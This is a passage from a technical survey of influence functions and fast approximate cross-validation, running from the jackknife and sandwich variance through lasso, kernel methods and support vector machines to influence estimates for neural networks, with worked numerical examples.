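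Cook's method relies on a well-behaved likelihood, but *Adaptive Influence Diagnostics in High-Dimensional Regression* (2025) cautions that one isn't always available. For example, when there are more predictors than cases, XᵀX has no inverse, so ordinary least squares has no unique fit to perturb.

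## The infinitesimal jackknife of 1972 and fast cross-validation

Cook used derivatives with respect to case weights to find the fragile parts of a fit. The same derivatives, combined over a whole dataset, can estimate how precise the fit is and how well it will predict new data. Both uses began as shortcuts for deleting observations one at a time.

### From deletions to derivatives

Hinkley (1977), in *Jackknifing in Unbalanced Situations*, credits Quenouille and Tukey with introducing the jackknife about two decades earlier, to reduce an estimate's bias and to attach a standard error to it. The analyst deletes each of the n observations in turn and recomputes the estimate, which gives n values θ̂₍ᵢ₎. The variance estimate is

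V = ((n − 1)/n) Σ (θ̂₍ᵢ₎ − their average)².

Deleting each of the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 in turn gives means of 4.75, 4.5, 4.25, 4 and 2.5. Their squared distances from the full mean, 4, add up to 3.125, so V is 2.5, which equals the textbook variance of a mean. The formula multiplies the sum by nearly 1 instead of dividing it by n because any two of these means share most of their data and so differ little. The method works for estimators that have no variance formula, but it requires n refits.

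Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a memorandum written at Bell Laboratories, lowered each observation's weight slightly instead of removing it. Each weight starts at 1/n. If Dᵢ is the derivative of the estimate with respect to the weight of observation i, lowering that weight by ε changes the estimate by about −εDᵢ. Letting ε go to zero turns the jackknife formula into

V = (1/n²) Σ Dᵢ².

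Jaeckel pointed out that Dᵢ is Hampel's influence curve, computed from the data instead of the unknown distribution. In large samples an estimator's variance is its mean squared influence divided by n, and Jaeckel's formula estimates this by averaging over the observations. For the five numbers the influences are −3, −2, −1, 0 and 6, so V is 50/25 = 2, which is a fifth too small. *Bias, Consistency, and Alternative Perspectives of the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2021) derives the same shortfall for the mean of any sample, where V is on average (n − 1)/n times the true variance.

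Jaeckel proved that both jackknives converge to the right variance if the estimator is a smooth enough function of the weights. Gottlieb proved in *Asymptotic equivalence of the jackknife and infinitesimal jackknife variance estimators* that the two agree in large samples for smooth functions of the mean and for some trimmed averages. They can differ when the estimator is not smooth. Small changes in the weights do not move the median of the five numbers, so the infinitesimal jackknife gives a variance of zero, while the ordinary jackknife gives 0.8.

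### The sandwich variance

For an M-estimator, the influence of observation i is −H⁻¹gᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of its loss. With several parameters, the square of an influence becomes the matrix DᵢDᵢᵀ, and Jaeckel's sum becomes

V = H⁻¹GH⁻¹/n, where G = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ.

Statisticians call this the sandwich variance, with G as the filling. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a correct model, G and H are approximately equal in large samples and V reduces to the usual H⁻¹/n. The sandwich remains valid in many cases where the model is wrong. Jaeckel derived the one-parameter version, and also the version for the slope of a regression line:

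V = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² eᵢ² / [Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²]²,

where eᵢ is the residual. The textbook formula assumes that every observation has the same error variance, and Jaeckel's does not. Economists mostly know this estimator from a 1980 paper by Halbert White.

Jaeckel added the condition that no small group of points should contribute too much to Σ(xᵢ − x̄)². The earlier five-point regression, with predictors 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 and responses 1 to 5, breaks it, because the last point contributes 36 of the total of 50. The three methods then disagree badly about the standard error of the slope:

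| Method | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|
| Infinitesimal jackknife | 0.069 |
| Textbook formula | 0.115 |
| Ordinary jackknife | 0.499 |

The point at x = 10 again has very little effect on the derivative. None of the three numbers is very reliable here, but the sevenfold gap between the two jackknives is a useful warning that the fit depends on one observation.

### Standard errors for random forests

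A decision tree predicts by sorting examples into groups according to their features. To stabilise the predictions, bagging grows a tree on each of many bootstrap samples and averages the trees' predictions. Each bootstrap sample consists of n examples drawn with replacement from the training data. A random forest also restricts each split in a tree to a random subset of the features.

A single tree has no useful derivative with respect to an example's weight, since its prediction stays constant and then jumps. The average over all possible bootstrap samples does have one, as Bradley Efron showed in 2012. Let Nᵢ be the number of times that example i appears in a bootstrap sample, and t the prediction of the tree grown on that sample. Raising the example's weight from 1/n by a small ε multiplies the probability of each bootstrap sample by about 1 + nε(Nᵢ − 1). The average prediction therefore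 changes by nε times the covariance of Nᵢ and t. This makes Dᵢ equal to n Cov(Nᵢ, t), and Jaeckel's formula becomes

V = Σ Cov(Nᵢ, t)².

The forest's existing trees are enough to estimate these covariances, so no tree needs to be grown again.

Wager, Hastie and Efron (2013), in *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests*, made the formula practical. With only B trees, each estimated covariance contains noise, and squaring the noise inflates V by about nv/B, where v is the variance of the predictions across trees. For 1,000 examples and 1,000 trees, the inflation is about v. They subtract this term, which reduces the number of trees required from the order of n^1.5 to the order of n. The corresponding version of the ordinary jackknife compares the trees that did not use a given example with all the trees, and it needs about 1.7 times as many trees for the same accuracy.

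On a spam-filtering task with 3,065 training emails and 57 features, they compared forests that considered 5, 19 or all 57 features at each split. The accuracies were almost the same (95.1%, 95.2% and 94.7%), but the standard errors suggested different weaknesses. Predictions from the 57-feature forest had large standard errors, so more data might improve them a good deal. Almost all predictions from the 5-feature forest had standard errors below 0.1, even when the forest gave an email a middling probability of being spam, so more data would probably not settle those uncertain cases.

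These standard errors measure how much a prediction would change with a new training set, so even an accurate prediction can have a large one. In a forest trained on the fuel consumption of 314 cars, the prediction for the 1982 Dodge Rampage was almost exactly right, at about 32 miles per gallon, but had a standard error of 2. The Rampage is part car and part truck, and Wager and colleagues suspect that the forest did not consistently group it with either.

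The two jackknives are also biased in opposite directions. The true variance is a sum V₁ + V₂ + V₃ + …, where V₁ comes from examples acting separately, V₂ from pairs, and so on. On average the infinitesimal jackknife captures only V₁, while the ordinary jackknife gives roughly V₁ + 2V₂ + 3V₃ + …. For a bagged regression on prostate cancer data, the estimates were 0.067 and 0.093, and Wager and colleagues suggest the average, 0.08, as a less biased estimate. In most of their simulations, however, the infinitesimal jackknife had the smallest mean squared error because it varied less from sample to sample. *Asymptotic Theory for Random Forests* (2014) later gave the method a theoretical basis for a large class of forests and used it to draw 95% confidence intervals around predicted house prices.

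### One fit and n corrections

Leave-one-out cross-validation estimates prediction error by fitting the model without each example, measuring the loss on that example, and averaging the n losses. Many analysts save time by leaving out a fifth or a tenth of the data at once. This can be misleading when there are many predictors, because losing that much data makes each fit worse. In simulations with 250 examples and 1,000 predictors, Rahnama Rad and Maleki (2018), in *A scalable estimate of the out-of-sample prediction error*, found that leaving out a third, a fifth or a tenth of the data overestimated the error, and that leaving out one example gave the least biased estimate. *Error bounds in estimating the out-of-sample prediction error using leave-one-out cross validation* (2020) gives theoretical support for leaving out one example in high-dimensional problems.

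The n refits are unnecessary if each can be approximated by correcting the full fit. Shao did this for variance estimates in the early 1990s, in *One-Step Jackknife for M-Estimators Computed Using Newton's Method*, and other researchers derived similar shortcuts for cross-validating kernel models. The correction can come from the influence formula, which is the infinitesimal jackknife, or from the Newton step, which also removes the deleted example's contribution to the curvature.

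For linear regression, the Newton step gives the exact deleted residual, e/(1 − h), where h is the example's leverage. The infinitesimal jackknife gives e(1 + h). In the five-point regression the difference is enormous:

| Estimate of mean squared prediction error | Value |
|---|---|
| Training error | 0.40 |
| Infinitesimal jackknife | 0.71 |
| Newton step (exact here) | 5.71 |

Almost all of the gap comes from the point at x = 10, with a leverage of 0.92.

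Rahnama Rad and Maleki worked out the Newton version for generalised linear models, which include linear, logistic and Poisson regression. In these models the loss depends on the parameters only through the linear predictor xᵀθ. They minimise the sum of the losses plus λ times a penalty on the parameters, where λ sets the penalty's strength. The approximate linear predictor for example i, from a fit that leaves it out, is

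xᵢᵀθ̂ + (ℓ′ᵢ/ℓ″ᵢ) × hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ).

- xᵢᵀθ̂ is the linear predictor from the full fit.
- ℓ′ᵢ is the first derivative of the example's loss with respect to the linear predictor. For squared and logistic loss it is the residual with its sign reversed.
- ℓ″ᵢ is the second derivative. It is 1 for half the squared error and π(1 − π) for logistic loss, where π is the fitted probability.
- hᵢ is a generalised leverage, ℓ″ᵢ xᵢᵀJ⁻¹xᵢ. The matrix J is the curvature of the whole objective, Σ ℓ″ⱼxⱼxⱼᵀ plus λ times the second derivatives of the penalty.

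Averaging each example's loss at its corrected predictor gives the approximate leave-one-out error. For logistic regression without a penalty, the formula is the same as Pregibon's one-step approximation. All n corrections use the same J⁻¹. Dropping the factor 1/(1 − hᵢ) gives the infinitesimal jackknife, so keeping it improves the approximation with practically no extra computation.

In their largest example, Rahnama Rad and Maleki fitted a Poisson regression with 10,000 parameters to 3,133 observations recorded from neurons in a rat's brain. Exact leave-one-out took 60,428 seconds, almost 17 hours, while the approximation took 7 seconds and closely followed the exact values, although the data did not satisfy their theory's assumptions. The theory covers smooth losses and penalties with normally distributed predictors. It bounds the error by roughly 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, when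 the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of observations, n.

Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, tested the correction that needs less computation. In 50 simulated datasets with 100 features, it consistently estimated a lower error than exact leave-one-out, as the formula e(1 + h) would suggest, but came much closer to the exact value than the training error did. It was also about ten times faster. They then clustered the activity of 1,000 mouse genes over 14 time points, using a model with about 39,000 parameters. Computing the Hessian took about 360 seconds and was feasible only because most of its entries were zero. Exact cross-validation took about as long in the smallest settings and up to ten times longer in the largest.

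They also found that the approximation worked poorly when the optimiser stopped before reaching a minimum, while the gradient was still fairly large, and that using a better optimiser fixed this.

### A guarantee for finite samples

Classical theory describes what happens as n goes to infinity. Giordano and colleagues bound the error for one fixed dataset and a chosen set of reweightings, such as all the ways to leave out k examples. They assume the following:

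- Each example's gradient is a smooth function of the parameters, which lie in a bounded region.
- The Hessian is invertible throughout that region, and its inverse never exceeds a fixed size.
- The gradients and second derivatives are bounded on average over the examples, as are the weights.
- The second derivatives change at a limited rate near the fitted parameters.

The bound depends on δ, the largest change that any of the chosen reweightings makes to the average gradient or the average second derivatives anywhere in the region. If δ is below a threshold, the error in the estimated parameters is at most a constant times δ². Leaving out k of the n examples gives a δ of at most about k/n times the largest gradient or second derivative. The error therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, and as fast as 1/n² if no single gradient grows with n. At the second rate, the error shrinks faster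 than the effect of one deletion, which is itself only of order 1/n.

For the mean of 1,000 numbers between 1 and 10, δ for one deletion is at most 0.009 and the constant is 2, so the theorem bounds the error at 0.00016. The actual error is at most 0.00001, while the deletion can move the mean by up to 0.009. With only five such numbers, δ can reach 1.8, which is above the threshold of 0.5, and the theorem gives no guarantee. The constant can also grow with the number of parameters, so the bound may be loose for large models. If the analyst deletes a fixed share of the data instead of a fixed number of examples, δ doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

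*A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2019) extends the method to higher-order terms of the Taylor series and bounds the approximation error with quantities that can be computed in practice.

### The lasso

The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. The absolute value has no derivative at zero, so neither correction applies directly. Rahnama Rad and Maleki replaced it with a smooth curve and then made the curve approach the absolute value. In the limit, the curvature at zero becomes infinite, which keeps the zero coefficients at zero. Their formula still works if the leverage is computed from only the active predictors, those with nonzero coefficients. For squared error, the estimate is again the average of (e/(1 − h))².

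This assumes that deleting an example leaves the set of active predictors unchanged, which is often false. The lasso can fit a single parameter θ to the five numbers by minimising the average of half the squared error plus λ|θ|. The estimate is then the mean minus λ, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 4.5 the estimate is 0. Deleting the 1 raises the mean to 4.75 and the estimate to 0.25, but the approximation keeps it at 0. With λ = 3 the estimate is 1. Deleting the 10 lowers it to 0, but the Newton correction overshoots to −0.5.

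Wilson, Kasy and Mackey (2020), in *Approximate Cross-validation*, proved that for smooth problems with enough curvature, both corrections give a cross-validation error within order 1/n² of the exact one. They also constructed a one-parameter lasso example in which the infinitesimal jackknife is off by order 1/n. They fixed this by approximating only the loss by a quadratic and keeping the exact penalty, so that coefficients can move to or from zero. Each correction requires solving a small optimisation problem of the kind that many lasso programs already solve at each step. On three biological datasets, with 72 to 148 samples and 587 to 1,225 variables, this method was 14 to 27 times faster than exact cross-validation, with relative errors below 2%. When they halved the penalty on one dataset, the average error rose to almost 14%, because the objective had less curvature.

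The simpler method usually works well even though it holds the active set fixed, and deleting an example can change that set. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *On the Accuracy of Approximate Leave-One-Out*, for problems where the number of predictors grows in proportion to n. They prove that deleting an example changes the status of only about √n predictors, up to logarithmic factors. These predictors were already close to the threshold, so wrongly holding them at zero or keeping them active does little harm. The expected error from fixing the active set is at most a constant times log^(3/2)(n)/√n. Leave-one-out itself typically differs from the true prediction error by about 1/√n, so the approximation loses little accuracy.

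Earlier theory was much weaker. Lin and colleagues calculate that a 2024 result by Arnab Auddy and colleagues implies an error of order n^(−1/24). At that rate, halving the error would take almost 17 million times as much data. In 2025 Pierre Bellec reached nearly 1/√n by a different method, under stricter conditions on the loss or the noise. The 2026 theorem allows heavy-tailed noise and correlated predictors, but it requires normally distributed predictors and a penalty that includes a squared term. It therefore covers the elastic net, which adds a squared term to the lasso penalty, but not the lasso itself.

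### Choosing a penalty

Analysts often use cross-validation to choose λ, by computing the error for many values of λ and taking the one with the lowest error. A good approximation to the error at each λ does not guarantee a good choice, because the error curve can have several minima. Wilson and colleagues found two minima in a ridge problem (where the penalty is the sum of squared coefficients) with only two parameters. If two minima are almost equally low, a tiny approximation error can change which one is chosen.

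For smooth problems, they prove that this has a limited effect. Under somewhat stronger conditions, the parameters chosen by approximate and exact cross-validation differ by order 1/n, which is usually negligible compared with the sampling error of order 1/√n. For the lasso, they guarantee only a difference of order 1/√n. In their example with n = 100, two values of λ have cross-validation errors within 0.0003 of each other but give estimates of 0.14 and 0.

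A worse problem arises when λ is small. Wilson and colleagues fitted a lasso logistic regression with 150 examples and 151 parameters. All the approximations matched exact cross-validation when λ was large. As λ shrank, the infinitesimal jackknife became so inaccurate that it led to a badly wrong choice of λ, and the relative error of the Newton version exceeded 100%. The version that keeps the exact penalty stayed much closer. Rahnama Rad and Maleki had also found that their approximation got worse at very small λ, but they did not consider this serious, since the best λ was usually far from that range.

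That reassurance does not apply to the infinitesimal jackknife. With squared error, its estimate of a deleted residual is e(1 + h), which is at most twice the training residual. In ridge regression with at least as many linearly independent predictors as examples, the training residuals go to zero as λ does, and so does the estimated prediction error, however badly the model overfits. The method will therefore always select the smallest penalty available. The Newton formula, e/(1 − h), is exact for ridge regression and does not have this flaw.

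## 2001 to 2014: Support vector machines and kernel methods

Ridge regression has finitely many coefficients, even with more predictors than examples. Kernel methods extend it to models with infinitely many, so there may be no Hessian matrix to invert. An influence function still exists, and its formula shows which kernel methods a single bad point can ruin.

### Kernels and the functions they define

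A kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards zero as they move apart. With γ = 0.1, it is 0.90 at a distance of 1 and 0.00005 at a distance of 10. Formally, a kernel is an inner product ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩, where the feature map Φ turns each input into a vector that may have infinitely many components. The linear kernel xᵀx′ has the feature map Φ(x) = x.

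Every kernel defines a space of functions, which contains all weighted sums f(x) = Σ cⱼK(xⱼ, x) and their limits. The squared norm of such a sum, ‖f‖² = Σ cᵢcⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs, is large for functions that vary sharply. The feature vector Φ(x) belongs to this space, and the value of f at x is the inner product ⟨f, Φ(x)⟩, so |f(x)| is at most ‖f‖ times √K(x, x). With a Gaussian kernel, two functions whose difference has a small norm therefore make similar predictions everywhere.

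To fit a model, we minimise the regularised risk,

(1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ‖f‖²,

over all functions in the space. If the loss is convex and λ is positive, there is exactly one minimiser. (With squared error and a linear kernel, this is ridge regression.) Setting the derivative to zero gives

2λf = −(1/n) Σ L′ᵢ Φ(xᵢ),

where L′ᵢ is the derivative of example i's loss with respect to the predicted value. The fitted function is therefore a weighted sum of n kernels, one centred on each training example, so a computer needs to find only n coefficients.

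### Influence in a function space

Christmann and Steinwart's *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition* (2004) gave conditions under which the influence function of kernel classifiers exists and is bounded. Their *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization* (2007) extended the analysis to regression, where the response can be any number and a single point can therefore distort the fit more.

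The derivation follows the same steps as for a finite parameter vector. Replace the average over the data with an average over Hampel's mixture, with the contamination at a point z = (x, y). Differentiating the first-order condition at ε = 0 gives

IF(z) = −S⁻¹[2λf + L′(y, f(x)) Φ(x)].

The operator S replaces the Hessian. It turns a function g into another function,

Sg = 2λg + E[L″ g(X) Φ(X)],

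where L″ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. The term 2λf appears because the mixture takes weight away from the other examples' losses but leaves the penalty at full strength, which shrinks the fit slightly.

Only the second term in the brackets depends on z. Its size is |L′| times the norm of Φ(x), which is √K(x, x), and applying S⁻¹ can multiply this by at most 1/(2λ). For a Gaussian kernel, K(x, x) is always 1, so a point's position cannot make its influence unlimited. Its response cannot do so either if the slope of the loss is bounded. The squared loss has slope 2|r| for a residual r, so a point's influence grows without limit as its response moves away from the fit. The logistic loss for regression, which is roughly quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones, has a slope of at most 1, so the estimator's gross-error sensitivity, measured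 in the norm of the function space, is finite.

Christmann and Steinwart point out that this product has the same structure as the influence of a Mallows estimator in linear regression, with one factor for the residual and another for the predictors. The bounded kernel limits the factor for the predictors, as the weight does in a Mallows estimator.

The formula for S requires a loss with two derivatives, which excludes the losses that support vector machines use. For these losses, Christmann and Steinwart bounded the change in the fit directly, without differentiating the estimator. If the slope of the loss is at most 1 and the kernel is Gaussian, their theorem implies that moving one of n data points anywhere changes the fitted function by at most 2/(nλ) in norm, and therefore by at most that much at any input.

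In one experiment, 101 points were scattered around the line y = x and one was moved to (−2, 100), with λ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1. For support vector regression, whose loss ignores small residuals and grows linearly beyond them, the bound guarantees that the fitted curve moves by no more than 0.40 anywhere, even if the point's y-value is raised to a million. Under squared loss with the same settings, the fitted value at x = −2 rises by about 3% of the distance the point moves, or roughly 3 for a move to 100 and 30 for a move to 1,000.

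Adding up to three copies of the point (100, 0), an outlier in the predictor, had a large effect on a fit with a linear kernel, but the Gaussian fit to the original points stayed stable. Near x = 100, however, the Gaussian prediction depends almost entirely on the added points, because the kernel value between them and the original points is practically zero. Christmann and Steinwart concluded that no one can expect robust predictions in regions with almost no data. The bound on influence weakens as the penalty λ shrinks, so a method with bounded influence can still be sensitive if λ is very small.

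### Cross-validation from a single fit

Debruyne, Hubert and Suykens (2008), in *Model Selection in Kernel Based Regression using the Influence Function*, used these results to choose the penalty and the kernel. In Hampel's mixture, deleting one of n examples corresponds exactly to ε = −1/(n − 1). The leave-one-out prediction can then be written as a Taylor series in ε, whose first-order term is given by the influence function. On a fixed dataset, the operator S becomes an n × n matrix. For squared error, this matrix has already been inverted to fit the model.

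One term of the series is often not enough. For squared error, each term is roughly h times the one before it, where h is the example's leverage, so the whole series sums to roughly the first term times 1/(1 − h). The first five terms give 97% of this sum when h = 0.5 but only 41% when h = 0.9. High leverage is common with a narrow kernel, because few other examples are close enough to affect the fit at a given point. Debruyne and colleagues therefore calculated the first few terms with a recursive formula and used the factor 1/(1 − h) to estimate the rest.

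On 50 noisy points from a sine curve, the exact leave-one-out error was more than 0.1, and the five-term version differed from it by 0.00003 on average. The older shortcut of dividing each residual by 1 − h was off by 0.0004. It isn't exact here because λ multiplies a penalty added to an average loss, so deleting an example also removes a share of the total penalty. Both differences are far too small to affect the choice of model. The new method is more useful for Huber's loss, where the fitted values are not a linear function of the responses and the older shortcut does not directly apply.

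They also found that a robust loss in the fit does not protect the choice of kernel from outliers. After adding an outlier at (4, 5) to the sine data, they fitted every model with Huber's loss, and the outlier affected the result only through the choice of kernel width. Cross-validation with squared error gave a width of 3.6, which made the curve too smooth. With absolute error it gave 2.3, and the fitted curve followed the sine much better.

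Their full procedure uses absolute error for selection and also chooses the point at which Huber's loss becomes linear. They compared it with squared loss on three real datasets, before and after corrupting ten training points in each. The table gives the mean squared error on clean test data, averaged over 20 random splits:

| Dataset | Training points | Squared loss, clean | Tuned Huber loss, clean | Squared loss, ten outliers | Tuned Huber loss, ten outliers |
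|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 450 | 10.58 | 10.79 | 37.54 | 12.78 |
| Ozone | 150 | 13.91 | 13.94 | 78.77 | 16.74 |
| Servo | 140 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.46 |

The protection adds little error on clean data if the corner of Huber's loss is chosen from the data. On one simulated dataset with normal errors, squared loss had an error of 1.30 and Huber's loss with a tuned corner had an error of 1.39. Fixing the corner at one standard deviation of the residuals raised the error to 3.02.

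The same series can approximate cross-validation that leaves out more than one example at a time. Leaving out one of t equal parts corresponds to ε = −1/(t − 1), which is −1/4 for five parts, however large the dataset. This is a much larger change than deleting a single example, so higher-order terms matter more. Liu, Jiang and Liao (2014) derived such terms in *Efficient Approximation of Cross-Validation for Kernel Methods using Bouligand Influence Function* and approximated this kind of cross-validation from a single fit. Their experiments supported the approximation's accuracy and efficiency.

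Christmann and Van Messem introduced the Bouligand influence function for losses with corners in *Bouligand Derivatives and Robustness of Support Vector Machines for Regression*. A Bouligand derivative may have different slopes in different directions. For example, |x| has slope -1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, and these two slopes are enough for a first-order approximation at zero.

### The corner of the hinge loss

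A support vector machine for classification gives each example a label y of 1 or −1 and predicts the sign of f(x). The product m = y f(x) is the example's margin, which is positive if the prediction is correct. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), is zero for margins of at least 1 and increases linearly as the margin falls below 1. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, m = 1, where it does not exist.

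This matters because training usually puts several examples exactly on the corner. A model with one weight w can be trained on three examples with margins 2w, w and 0.5w by minimising ½w² plus the sum of their hinge losses. The minimum is at w = 1, where the second example is exactly on the corner. Deleting the third example leaves the minimum at w = 1. But if we set the hinge's second derivative to zero, the only curvature comes from the penalty ½w² and equals 1, so the influence formula predicts that w will fall by 0.5. The formula omits the second example's loss, which would start to rise as soon as w fell and so keeps w at 1.

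Cauwenberghs and Poggio, in *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning* (2001), had shown how to calculate a deletion exactly. Each training example has a coefficient between 0 and a limit C, and belongs to one of three groups:

| Group | Margin | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored examples | above 1 | 0 |
| Margin support vectors | exactly 1 | between 0 and C |
| Error support vectors | below 1 | C |

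Deleting an ignored example does not change the solution. To delete any other example, the algorithm gradually lowers its coefficient to zero. At the same time, it solves a linear system to adjust the coefficients of the margin support vectors so that their margins stay at 1. The other examples' margins change linearly until one example reaches the boundary of its group. The algorithm then moves that example to its new group, updates the inverse matrix and continues. In the one-weight problem, where C is 1, the deleted example's coefficient falls from 1 to 0 while that of the example on the corner rises from 0.5 to 1, and w does not change.

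Cauwenberghs and Poggio called this procedure "unlearning". Repeating it for every example takes about as long as training the model with their incremental algorithm, which they ran on datasets of up to several thousand points. The inverse matrix takes memory proportional to the square of the number of margin support vectors. Cauwenberghs and Poggio noted that an earlier approximation by Manfred Opper and Ole Winther amounts to extending the first straight segment of the path to the end. This approximation worked well in most cases, but not all. A derivative that accounts for the corner is the slope of this first segment, so it fails when examples change groups along the way.

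Koh and Liang smoothed the corner instead. They trained a linear support vector machine to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, picked a test image that it classified wrongly, and retrained the model without each of the 100 most influential training images in turn. With the second derivative at the corner set to zero, influence greatly overestimated the changes in the test loss. They then kept the trained weights but computed influence with a smooth approximation to the hinge,

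t log(1 + exp((1 − m)/t)),

which approaches the hinge as t goes to zero. With t = 0.001, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.95. It was still 0.91 with t = 0.1.

Smoothing works because it gives the corner a large but finite curvature, 1/(4t). In the model with one weight, this changes the predicted fall in w as follows:

| Loss used to compute influence | Predicted fall in w |
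|---|---|
| Hinge, second derivative set to zero | 0.5 |
| Smoothed hinge, t = 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Smoothed hinge, t = 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Exact deletion | 0 |

Security researchers had already differentiated the conditions that define these three groups to attack support vector machines in 2012.

### Wide neural networks as kernel methods

The n coefficients of a kernel model can also replace the parameters of some neural networks. *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (Sun and Valaee, 2026) starts from a linearised network, which approximates the original network's output by its tangent at reference parameters θ′, usually the random initial values. The output is then linear in the parameters, and each input's feature vector is the gradient of the original network's output at θ′. The inner product of two such gradients is the neural tangent kernel.

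If training penalises ‖θ − θ′‖², the first-order condition makes θ̂ − θ′ a weighted sum of the training examples' gradients, just as a fitted kernel function is a weighted sum of kernels. The change in the parameters after a deletion is also a weighted sum of these gradients. Sun and Valaee therefore work with the weights, one for each output of each training example. They prove that, whichever examples remain, fitting the weights and fitting the parameters each have a unique solution, and each solution determines the other. The theorem requires a loss that is convex in the network's output, a positive penalty, and linearly independent gradients. Linear independence requires at least as many parameters as weights.

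A deleted example's weight must fall to zero, so the method only has to solve for the remaining examples' weights. One network had three hidden layers of 1,024 units and learned to classify 2,000 digit images into ten classes. It has about 2.9 million parameters but only 20,000 example weights, one for each image and class. In tests that deleted between 10% and 90% of the data, solving for the example weights was generally faster than solving for the parameters, and the two methods came about equally close to the results of retraining.

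The saving depends on the dataset being small, because the method needs the kernel between every pair of outputs and examples. That is 400 million numbers for the 2,000 images, and it would be 360 billion for all 60,000 training images in MNIST.

Some infinitely wide networks have a known formula for the kernel, so the method works even when there is no finite parameter vector. Sun and Valaee deleted half the training data of two such networks and accurately predicted the changes at ten test points. Their formula uses the curvature of the remaining data, as a Newton step does, so its predicted outputs should be exact for the network trained with squared error. The step is only approximate for cross-entropy, so the network trained with that loss is the more informative test.

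For an ordinary finite network, the accuracy of the estimates depends on how closely training follows the linearised version. Sun and Valaee trained a network to distinguish 3s from 8s under several penalties. A larger penalty kept the parameters near θ′ and brought the influence estimates closer to the results of retraining, but it also made the network less accurate on test images. They suggest that the method may work better for fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning can leave the parameters close to their pretrained values.

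## 2017 to 2020: Explaining the predictions of neural networks

Earlier researchers could invert the Hessian, H, because their regressions and kernel models were small. Koh and Liang wanted influence estimates for networks with millions of parameters. Forming and inverting H takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for n examples and p parameters, and with a million parameters H has a trillion entries.

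### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

For each test example, Koh and Liang compute one inverse-Hessian-vector product, s = H⁻¹∇L(z_test, θ̂), without computing H⁻¹ itself. Both of their methods for finding s use H only to multiply vectors. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. In 1994 Barak Pearlmutter published a way to compute Hv exactly, without storing H, in about the time it takes to compute a gradient.

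One method finds s by minimising ½tᵀHt − tᵀ∇L(z_test, θ̂), whose gradient, Ht − ∇L(z_test, θ̂), is zero exactly when t = s. Conjugate gradients, a standard algorithm for minimising quadratics, needs one product with H per step, and each product takes a pass through all n training examples. The algorithm reaches the exact answer after p steps but usually gets close much sooner.

The other method, which Naman Agarwal and colleagues developed under the name LiSSA, samples the training data. If the eigenvalues of H lie between 0 and 1, which rescaling the loss can ensure, then

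H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …

The recursion sⱼ = v + (I − H)sⱼ₋₁, starting from s₀ = v, applies this series to the test gradient v. If H is the number 0.5 and v is 1, the steps give 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. Koh and Liang replace H at each step with the second-derivative matrix of one randomly chosen training example. The result after t steps is noisy, so they repeat the procedure r times and average the results.

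The series converges slowly in directions where the risk is nearly flat. If H is 0.01, its inverse is 100, but the first 100 terms sum to only 63, and it takes 459 terms to come within 1%. Reweighting also moves the parameters furthest in these directions, so stopping too early can remove a large part of the influence.

This method takes on the order of np + rtp operations to compute the influence of every training example on one test loss. Koh and Liang's logistic regression on handwritten digits had 55,000 training images and 7,840 parameters, and they used 10 repeats of 5,000 steps. By these formulas, the method took about 4,700 times fewer operations than forming and inverting H would have.

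### Influence and similarity

A simpler way to explain a prediction is to show the most similar training examples. In logistic regression, it is easy to see how influence differs from similarity. With labels y of 1 or −1, the influence of a training example on a test loss is

−y_test y × σ(−y_test θ̂ᵀx_test) × σ(−y θ̂ᵀx) × x_testᵀH⁻¹x,

where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). Each σ factor is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. If all the inputs have the same length, the nearest neighbour is the training example with the largest x_testᵀx. Influence adds a factor for how badly the model fits the training example, and it puts H⁻¹ between the two inputs.

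Koh and Liang removed these additions one at a time in a model that distinguishes 1s from 7s. Without the training-loss factor, many images that the model already fitted well appeared influential. Without H⁻¹, every training image with the test image's label appeared helpful and every other image harmful, because pixel values, and therefore x_testᵀx, are never negative. In fact, many of the harmful images had the same label as the test image.

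A two-pixel example shows how this happens. Suppose the pixels are usually bright together, so that H has 0.10 on its diagonal and 0.08 off it. The test image is (1, 0), and a training image with the same label is (0.3, 1). Their inner product is 0.3, but x_testᵀH⁻¹x is −13.9, so the training image is harmful. Giving it more weight raises the model's weight on the second pixel. The other training images limit the increase in the two weights' total, so the weight on the first pixel, the only one that is bright in the test image, falls.

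### Comparison with retraining

Koh and Liang checked their influence estimates on a test image that the digit model misclassified. They took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence and retrained the model without each one in turn. When they computed s with conjugate gradients, the predicted changes in the test loss closely matched the actual changes. The sampled series was also accurate, although its 50,000 random draws could not have covered all 55,000 training images. Even a single repeat of 5,000 steps identified the most influential images.

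They then tried a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across a whole image. To make repeated retraining practical, they used a tenth of the digits and a network with only 2,616 parameters. Training had not reached a minimum after 500,000 steps, since another 500,000 lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian was not positive definite, so they added damping of 0.01. For each of the 100 most influential images, they removed the image and retrained for 30,000 steps from the trained weights. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86.

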